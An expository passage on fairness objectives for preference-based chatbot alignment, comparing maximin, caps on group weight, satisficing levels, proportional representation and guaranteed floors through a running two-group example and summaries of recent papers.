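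### Mixing in the average

Ramesh and colleagues set out their blend of worst-group and average training in an appendix. They write it in losses. In terms of rewards, the developers would maximise

(1 − χ) · Σ μᵤ · E[rᵤ] + χ · min over u of E[rᵤ]

where χ is the share of the objective that depends on the worst-off group, and the μᵤ are fixed group weights that add up to 1. In the game between the developers and an opponent who picks the weights, the opponent now controls only a share χ of the total.

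If the fixed weights are population shares, always answering A scores 0.86 − 0.76χ in the running example, and always answering B scores 0.2. H controls the outcome only when χ is above 0.868. Most developers who wanted a compromise would choose a much lower χ and get A.

Ramesh and colleagues note that the fixed weights can instead be equal for all groups. This lowers H's threshold to 0.75 and makes the result depend on how the developers divide people into groups. Suppose χ is 0.5 and the developers split H into four groups, perhaps by age, but leave M as one. H's members then hold four fifths of the fixed half of the weight and all of the other half, or 0.9 in total, so the chatbot always answers B. Population shares avoid this problem because dividing a group also divides its share.

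*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a similar limit to train a model that still works when its users differ from the people in its training data. The group weights can move away from the groups' shares of the data only within a fixed radius, so no group's weight can exceed its share by more than that radius. The algorithm reweights groups much as Ramesh and colleagues' does, but moves the weights back inside the radius whenever they leave it. In the running example, H would need a radius of 0.825 to take control.

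These limits allow small groups very different weights. The table gives the largest weight a group can have under each method when the method is set to cap a group with 5 per cent of users at 0.50.

| Group's share of users | Share divided by α (α = 0.1) | Blend with the average (χ = 0.474) | Share plus a radius (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
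| 30% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Under the blend or the radius, a tiny group keeps nearly half the weight. One user in a million could still change the chatbot's answer for everybody if that user gained slightly more than each of the others lost. This helps a tiny group with a serious complaint and a tiny group of extremists equally. Dividing by α gives both almost no influence. None of these formulas can treat the two groups differently, because the limit depends only on a group's size.

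The evidence from trained models is thin. Jian and Yang tested their method on short texts expressing emotions, and a clustering algorithm formed the groups from the wording of prompts and responses. When they changed the mix of groups at test time, limited reweighting alone raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.15 to 76.76 per cent on a model with half a billion parameters, and lowered it from 83.44 to 83.39 per cent on a model with one billion. The full method reached 81.65 per cent on the smaller model, but it also guards against reworded prompts and unreliable labels, and the prompt part alone reached 80.43 per cent. So the group weights contributed little in this test, which also didn't involve groups of people who disagree.

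Their theory also shows that a cap doesn't make up for a lack of data on small groups. The upper bound on the trained model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices from that group.

### Counting satisfaction only up to a level

Developers can cap each group's satisfaction instead of its weight. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that inequality among people who have enough isn't in itself a problem. Developers can apply this idea to a worst-group objective by treating any reward above a chosen level as equal to that level. If several policies tie, they can pick the one with the highest average reward.

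This works as intended when the worst-off group is doing well. In the version of the example where H truly rated A at 0.8 and B at 0.9, plain maximin gives A seven times out of eight. If a rating of 0.8 is enough, A satisfies both groups, so the chatbot always gives A. Each member of M gains 0.0875 and each member of H loses 0.0125.

In the original example the result depends heavily on the level.

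| Level that counts as enough | Share of A | M's reward | H's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 80% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 or more | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the level at 0.1, A gives both groups enough. But hardly anyone would call 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 enough unless they already knew it produced the answer they wanted. At a more natural level, such as 0.5, H falls short under every policy, so the objective is plain maximin again.

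Frankfurt's own view doesn't lead to maximin. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. Sharing equally would kill all ten, so the sensible course is to save eight. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that can give enough to M but not to H should answer A. To get this result, the developers would have to replace maximin with an objective that maximizes the number of people who have enough. That objective would also abandon anyone the model can't yet serve well, including speakers of a rare language.

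Adding up the capped satisfaction of all users doesn't help much either. With the cap at 0.5, the best policy gives A 43 per cent of the time. M gets exactly 0.5 and H gets 0.157. Giving A more often would raise M's reward towards 0.9, but gains above the cap don't count, so any loss to H lowers the total.

Frankfurt thought that a person has enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. The second condition matters for expensive tastes, because Louis's discontent without plovers' eggs may not be reasonable. A reward model can't determine whether it is. Developers would also need ratings, which are easy to falsify. If the level is 0.1, H can report 0 for A and 0.1 for B, and the chatbot will always give B.

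### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, drop the minimum altogether. They define a group as the people who share a favourite answer, and they want the chatbot to give each answer about as often as people favour it. They ask four things of a training method:

- If people come to rank an answer higher, the chatbot must not give it less often.
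- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the chatbot must give the preferred one at least as often.
- The chatbot must give each group's favourite answer at least some guaranteed fraction of the time that the group's size would justify.
- A group that misreports its preferences can't push its favourite answer past a limit that depends on the group's size.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide meets all four conditions perfectly. But developers who have only pairwise comparisons can't always do this when there are three or more answers. Kim and colleagues describe two populations that show why. In the first, three equal groups rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2. In the second, two thirds of people rank them 1-2-3 and one third rank them 3-2-1. In both, two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Yet answer 2 is the favourite of a third of people in the first population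 and of nobody in the second.

Their method estimates the largest possible size of each group. If an answer wins only 25 per cent of the comparisons against some rival, then at most 25 per cent of people can have it as their favourite, because everyone who did would have chosen it over that rival. The method uses each answer's lowest win rate against any rival as its limit, then gives the answers in proportion to their limits. For the two populations above, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the chatbot gives the answers 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time. In both populations, every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share.

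The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with m answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can always give every group more than 2/m of its share. With 20 answers, that limit is a tenth of the group's share.

They illustrate their protection against lying with a case they use against ordinary RLHF. Of every 100 people, 30 rank three answers 1-2-3, 45 rank them 2-1-3 and 25 rank them 3-1-2. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF always picks the answer that beats the most alternatives on average, which here is answer 1. If the 45 people pretend to rank answer 1 last, RLHF always picks their favourite, answer 2. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises how often answer 2 is picked from 36 to 45 per cent, which matches the group's share of the population.

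That is the most the group could have achieved. In general, a group with share s whose favourite has limit u can't push it past u/(u + 1 − s). A group with 5 per cent of people and a limit of 0.05 stays at 5 per cent. If many other people ranked its favourite second, so that it won half the comparisons against every rival, the group could reach 34 per cent at most. Groups can therefore still gain by lying, but only up to this bound.

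Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They compared it with RLHF and with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Films recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78 per cent of the time, but RLHF gave some groups' favourites no chance. Films recommended by the proportional method won 60 per cent of the time, and the worst-served group got 49 per cent of its proportional share. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method that leans slightly towards popular answers.

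The results for language models are mixed, and Kim and colleagues call them initial evidence. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to name favourite colours. The worst-served group got 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with none under direct preference optimisation, but people preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 62 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. On general prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the worst-served group's figure rose from 38 to 50 per cent when the groups differed over style, but only from 13 to 14 per cent when they differed over expertise.

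In the running example, if people always choose the answer they like better, the method gives the same result as letting a randomly chosen user decide, and the chatbot gives A 95 per cent of the time. It would not give B more often even if B were worth 0.9 to H. If people instead choose as inconsistently as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their rewards, A wins only 66 per cent of comparisons, and the chatbot gives B 34 per cent of the time. Inconsistent answers from M's members then count as support for B.

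### Lying and being counted

A cap on weight can make lying useless, though it doesn't remove the incentive to lie. With α at 0.1 and honest ratings, H gets nothing. If H claims that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, its claimed gain is larger than M's loss, so the chatbot gives A only 47 per cent of the time. An α above 0.122 would prevent this, because even the most extreme rating on the form couldn't outweigh M's loss of 0.7 per person.

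A group can also try to look bigger. With α at 0.1, H takes control if its measured share reaches 8.75 per cent. If the developers measure shares from a panel of 1,000 annotators, 50 of them from H, 42 extra H accounts would be enough. Under plain maximin, H already had control without adding anyone, so the cap makes manipulation harder but also gives groups a new reason to recruit. Developers can reduce the risk by measuring shares among verified users instead of volunteers, though H's real share may be hard to measure if nobody declares their group.

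Even an honest count of group sizes depends on how the developers define the groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that some categories of people were dropped and others merged to make each survey group large enough to have a stable most common answer. The published results cover 13 groups and omit respondents who fitted none of them. Those people would have zero weight under any cap based on group size. If developers merged a small group into a larger one, its members would count towards the larger group's limit, but their preferences would be lost in the larger group's average.

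### Choosing the number

Near the threshold, a tiny change in a cap can reverse the outcome. With α at 0.058, the chatbot always answers A and M gets 0.90. With α at 0.057, it always answers B and M gets 0.20. No argument about fairness is precise enough to justify one of these values over the other, so developers choosing between them would in effect be choosing the answer. The penalty for departing from the reference model makes the jump smaller. When its weight β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the same change in α lowers the share of A only from 53 to 50 per cent.

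*Who Should We Listen to More?* uses a smoother rule to divide a limited budget of human labels among simulated users. The rule adds a constant to each user's score, raises the result to a power, and weights it by how much the application is meant to serve that user. Lower powers favour users with low scores. In the running example with population weights, the rule gives A 95 per cent of the time at the settings used in the paper's experiments, a power of −5 and a constant of 0.5. That falls to 46 per cent at a power of −10 and 22 per cent at −20. The change is gradual, but the fixed weights don't cap anyone's influence. The paper proves that once the power is low enough, the best division of labels is the maximin one whatever the weights are, provided that only one division is best by the maximin standard.

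Developers can defend a value of α by explaining what it means for individuals. With α at 0.1, nobody counts for more than ten times what they would in a simple average. Someone in M can understand that limit and dispute it. The share χ is harder to explain this way, because it allows a person in a tiny group to count hundreds of thousands of times as much as anybody else.

The developers can also treat the cap as insurance against a change in who uses the chatbot, which is Jian and Yang's reason for it. Setting α to 0.5 guards against any change in which no group's share of users more than doubles. Records of how the mix of users has changed could show whether that is cautious enough. To justify B on these grounds, the developers would have to think that H might grow from 5 to 87.5 per cent of users. This argument is not about what the worst-off are owed, and it supports giving a small group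 extra weight only if the group might become a large one.

A developer might instead set α to the size of the smallest group that deserves full maximin protection. If that size is 5 per cent, H controls the chatbot again. The developer could exclude H by raising α to 6 per cent, but this would also reduce the protection of every group between 5 and 6 per cent, whatever its members want.

Developers should choose a value before they see which groups it favours, whatever their reason for choosing it, and then report how far it could move before the chatbot's behaviour changed. In the running example the behaviour switches at 0.057, so it would be the same whether a developer chose 0.1 or followed a critic who preferred 0.2. If H rated B at 0.9, the switch would come at 0.107, and the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 would change what everybody got.

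## Would guaranteed minimums work better than maximin?

A maximin objective favours the worst-off group however little that group can gain. Developers could instead promise every group a minimum level, called a floor, and maximise average reward among the policies that keep the promise. They would look for the policy with the highest

Σ μᵤ · E[rᵤ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[rᵤ] ≥ fᵤ for every group u

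where μᵤ is group u's share of users and fᵤ is its floor. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a simpler version with a main population, whose reward they maximise, and one protected group, which has a floor.

In the running example, a floor of 0.12 for H produces the same chatbot as counting satisfaction only up to 0.12. It gives A 80 per cent of the time, and the average reward is 0.728. But floors can differ between groups, and developers can calculate how much each one lowers the average reward.

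### The price of a floor

Raising H's floor by another 0.01 lowers the share of A by 10 percentage points and the average reward by 0.066. The average reward therefore falls by 6.6 times as much as the floor rises. This ratio is called the floor's Lagrange multiplier. It is zero if the group would reach its floor anyway, as H does for any floor up to 0.10.

The price differs greatly between the three versions of H that showed when a taste is expensive.

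| What H prefers to A | H's score for it | M's score for it | Price of raising H's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that hardly pleases H and that M dislikes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| An answer that H likes and M dislikes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| An answer that H likes and M barely minds | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |

In the last row, H's preferred answer also has the highest average, so any floor up to 0.90 leaves the average unchanged. Developers who calculated the effect of each floor before training could see which ones would leave other users much worse off. They would still have to ask why, because meeting a group's urgent need can also require a large sacrifice from others.

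Adding the shadow price of 6.6 to H's population weight of 0.05 gives 6.65, against 0.95 for M, so H holds 87.5 per cent of the total weight, the same as under maximin and regret. The floor limits H's influence only by ending it once H has 0.12. Group size matters as little as it did before. If H were one user in a million, the shadow price would be 7, and a floor of 0.12 would still leave every other user 0.14 worse off.

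With a floor of 0.20, the chatbot must always give B, as it does under maximin, and no policy can give H more than 0.20. Floors that are achievable separately can also be impossible to meet together. A policy can guarantee M 0.5 or H 0.16, but not both, because M's floor requires A at least 43 per cent of the time and H's requires it at most 40 per cent.

### Limiting the loss instead

Developers can reverse the objective by limiting how much average reward they will lose and maximising the lowest group's reward within that limit. In the running example, the best average is 0.86. If the chatbot must keep 90 per cent of that, or 0.774, it gives A about 87 per cent of the time, so M gets 0.809 and H gets 0.113.

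A floor of 0.113 for H would produce the same chatbot as the limit on average loss, but the two rules respond differently when the scores change. Suppose H's members rate both answers 0.05 lower because they have become harder to please or are lying. With a floor of 0.12, the share of A drops from 80 to 30 per cent and M's reward from 0.76 to 0.41. With the limit on average loss, the share of A stays at 87 per cent.

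The limit protects the majority from an expensive taste, but it guarantees nothing to any particular group. It also allows a wasteful trade. Maximin imposes as much loss as the developers allow, so each member of M loses 0.09 to give each member of H a gain of 0.013.

Another problem with a percentage limit is that it depends on where the scale starts. If the developers added 1 to every score, keeping 90 per cent of the best average would let the chatbot reduce A to 72 per cent. A fixed limit, such as a loss of 0.086, has the same effect on both scales.

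### Finding the prices for a language model

The obvious way to find the weights is to train the model, raise the weight for any group below its floor, lower it for any group above, and train again. Huang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and may not converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum requirements for several objectives at once and gives a version of this procedure that provably converges.

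The alternative is Huang and colleagues' method of computing the prices before a single round of training. Their floors are margins, so the trained model must beat the reference model by an amount bⱼ on each constrained score gⱼ. For any set of prices λ, the best policy has a known formula, and its value is

D(λ) = β · Eₓ[ ln E₀[exp((r + Σ λⱼ · (gⱼ − ḡⱼ − bⱼ)) / β)] ]

Here r is the main reward, ḡⱼ is the average of gⱼ under the reference model, Eₓ averages over prompts and E₀ averages over the reference model's answers. The right weights on the constrained scores are the ones that minimize D. The slope of D in each weight equals the amount by which that score exceeds its floor, so answers sampled from the reference model are enough to show which way to adjust the weight. Training then uses the main reward plus each constrained score multiplied by its weight.

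Suppose the reference model in the running example gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. A floor of 0.12 for H then requires a weight of 5.2 on H's reward. This is below 6.6 because the penalty for leaving the reference model already limits how often the chatbot gives A. With that weight, A scores 0.139 higher than B, so the chatbot gives A four times as often as B.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model with eight safety margins. They computed the weights on safety from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the safety gains after training were close to those predicted. This is good evidence that developers can find such a weight before training, at least for a single safety constraint.

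Latham and Moharrami examine what happens when the reward models are wrong. A small error in the main population's reward does little damage, because damage grows with the square of the error. An error in the protected group's reward does damage in direct proportion to its size and to how much the average falls for each unit increase in the floor. The worst case is therefore a small, hard-to-satisfy group, because there is little data on it and raising its floor lowers the average sharply. Their cautious algorithm raises the floor by the largest likely error, so that the group gets its minimum even if the estimate is too optimistic. In the running example, an allowance of 0.02 would raise H's floor to 0.14, reduce the share of A to 60 per cent and lower the average from 0.728 to 0.596.

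Latham and Moharrami's experiment maximised safety with a floor on helpfulness, using a public dataset whose labels record which of two answers is safer and which is more helpful. They set the floor at 70 per cent of the estimated available improvement in helpfulness. The reference policy fell short of the floor by 0.239. The trained policy fell short by 0.0006 on the training data and cleared the floor on the test data. They caution that the scores are learned and do not measure anyone's welfare, and that treating a floor as protection for a group requires labels from that group and a justified threshold.

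They also stress that the guarantee holds only on average over prompts. A chatbot could meet H's floor by giving H's members recipes they like, even if it answers their medical questions badly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later safety methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of outcomes. Developers could also set separate floors for the subjects that matter most.

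### Do suitable weights always exist?

Since each price acts as extra weight, developers might hope to meet every minimum by choosing the right group weights. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves that if the groups don't overlap and some division of a labelling budget meets every group's minimum, then there are positive weights, equal within each group, for which at least one of the best divisions meets every minimum. Maximising the plain average can instead leave a group with a score arbitrarily close to zero when it could have had a score of 1.

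The theorem is about allocating human labels, and its minimums apply to how accurately the training labels reflect people's preferences, not to the reward that the final policy gives each group. The experiments suggest that the two can differ considerably. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the simulated people raised the accuracy score of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. But in models trained on two of the datasets, no measure of how well the models predicted those people's preferences varied by more than 0.13 points across four training settings.

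The words "at least one" also matter, because other equally good policies may break the promise. In the running example, a weight of 0.875 on H makes every mix of A and B equally good. Giving A 80 per cent of the time keeps the promise, but always giving A scores just as well and breaks it. The developers need either the penalty for leaving the reference model or the floor itself to select the right mix.

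### Aiming at a target set

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) starts from the combinations of scores each group would accept. One group might want harmlessness and humour both above some level, while another lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Each group's acceptable combinations form its target set, and the overlap of all the sets is the consensus target. The method finds the point in the consensus target nearest to the model's current average scores, trains the model on the weighted average of scores that moves it towards that point, and repeats.

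Suppose the target is for every score to be at least c, and let c* be the maximin value, the highest minimum that any policy can achieve. Xiong and Singh prove that with m scores, the resulting policy's lowest score falls below c* by at most (√m + 1)·|c* − c|. A target near c* therefore gives nearly the maximin result.

If M's and H's rewards are the two scores, c* is 0.2. With c at 0.2, the chatbot always gives B, as it would under maximin. With c at 0.5, no policy reaches the target, and the nearest one gives A 36 per cent of the time. With c at 1, that rises to 96 per cent, because M can move much closer to the target than H can. A target far above c* therefore favours the group that is easier to please. With c at 0.12, any share of A up to 80 per cent meets the target, so the developers need another goal, such as average reward, to choose among these policies.

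Xiong and Singh's experiments gave mixed results. On the lower of two scores, their method did better than MaxMin-RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but slightly worse for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). In tests with two invented groups, it came closer to the consensus target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did in seven of ten settings. The theory behind such methods, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, assumes a convex target set and an exactly optimal response at each step. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that training a large neural network doesn't satisfy those assumptions.

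### Floors that no policy can reach

If H's floor is 0.5, H stays below it, so the weight on H's reward never stops rising and the chatbot moves towards always giving B. A floor that is too high therefore gives H the same control as maximin, and a hard-to-satisfy group is most likely to have such a floor.

Developers can check for this before training. Latham and Moharrami compute the best policy for the protected group and see whether it clears the floor by a safe margin. If it doesn't, their cautious algorithm stops and reports the problem. The check also gives an upper limit on the price. Always giving B lowers average reward by 0.66 and clears a floor of 0.12 by 0.08, so the price can't exceed 0.66/0.08, or 8.25.

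Another response is to allow shortfalls below the floor but penalise them. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) does this for forecasting models, relaxing each requirement until the gain in average performance from relaxing it further equals the extra penalty. Suppose the developers set H's floor at 0.5 and subtract k/2 times the squared shortfall from the average. The chatbot always gives A when k is below 16.5, gives A 30 per cent of the time when k is 20, and always gives B when k is above 22. This avoids the problem of an impossible floor, but the developers then have to justify their choice of k as well.

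With a squared penalty on shortfalls, each guaranteed minimum is missed in proportion to its shadow price, which is how much the main objective would improve per unit if that minimum were lowered slightly. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives this result for a different training problem. The minimums that hold back the objective most are therefore missed by the most. That seems right for someone like Dworkin's Louis, who cultivated a taste for plovers' eggs, but wrong for the blind child in another of Dworkin's examples, whose needs are also expensive.

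### What should a floor measure?

The simplest floor is each group's score under the reference model. Pairwise choices are enough to enforce it, because adding a constant to a group's scores shifts the floor by the same amount. An absolute floor, such as 0.12, requires the developers to fix the zero point first. But the reference level may be arbitrary, and it lets opposed groups block any change, as it did when it served as the fallback in bargaining. If the reference model writes a rare language badly, the floor guarantees its speakers nothing better.

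An absolute floor on satisfaction brings the expensive-tastes problem back. A floor of 0.5 for everyone is easy to meet for M and impossible to meet for H. The developers could set a lower floor for H, but they would then be promising H less because it is hard to please. Either choice requires a view about what H is entitled to, which satisfaction scores don't provide.

Rawls avoided this difficulty by measuring people's shares of primary goods instead of their satisfaction. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a short list of things owed to everyone, such as accurate answers, respectful treatment and language the user can understand. The table shows the results of applying both kinds of floor to four versions of H, all of which score A at 0.10 and B at 0.20.

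| Why H scores A low | Satisfaction floor of 0.12 | Floors for accuracy, respect and usable language |
|---|---|---|
| H wants a source for every claim | A 80% of the time | Always A |
| A mocks H | A 80% of the time | An answer that doesn't mock H |
| The chatbot writes H's language badly | A 80% of the time | Neither answer passes, so H needs better training data |
| H dislikes A's respect for group T | A 80% of the time | Always A, since B demeans T |

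The satisfaction floor treats all four groups alike. The list separates them because it specifies what the answers must contain. In the third row, the answers don't meet the list's requirements, which is a reason for the developers to improve the model instead of changing everyone's answers.

Some items are easy to measure. Developers can mark answers to the same factual questions in every language and ask fluent readers whether the text makes sense. For qualities that are harder to define, they can check scores against an outside judgement, as *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does for harmlessness. The paper grouped a model's answers by their score from a reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge each group. GPT-4 rated over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the paper set its threshold at −12. It describes choosing thresholds as not particularly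 difficult in practice, which is probably too optimistic for respect, where the result can depend on who judges.

A list of basic entitlements also leaves out harmless minority tastes. Few people would say that everyone is owed brief film reviews, so the minority that wanted them in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment would have no claim under such a list. Their preference could count only through the average reward that developers maximise once the guaranteed minimums are met. Even then, developers would need a separate reward model for each group, since a single model would lose the minority's preference again.

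### Arguing for a higher floor

H's members can manipulate a satisfaction floor with the same lie that defeats a cap on satisfaction. They rate A at 0 and B exactly at the floor. Hiding the floor would make this lie harder to get right, because if they rate even B below the floor, the floor becomes impossible to meet.

Guaranteeing a group a margin over the reference model gives it a reason to understate its preference, whereas under regret it gained by exaggerating. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and H must do better than it by 0.02. If H's members choose honestly, picking B over A 52.5 per cent of the time, the chatbot gives A 30 per cent of the time. If they pick B only 51 per cent of the time, their fitted preference is so weak that the chatbot must always give B to produce the margin. If H is promised only that it will do no worse than before, this lie has no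 effect, because the strength of the preference cancels out.

Groups can also lobby over the floors. A faction within M could ask for its own guarantee, and an additional floor can never raise the average. If the guarantees were a list of entitlements, the members of H who want a source for every claim might argue that answers without sources aren't accurate enough to use. They might be right about medical advice, but they would have to persuade other people that users need the sources, which is harder than reporting a low score. Publishing how much each proposed floor would lower other groups' scores would let those groups take part in the argument.
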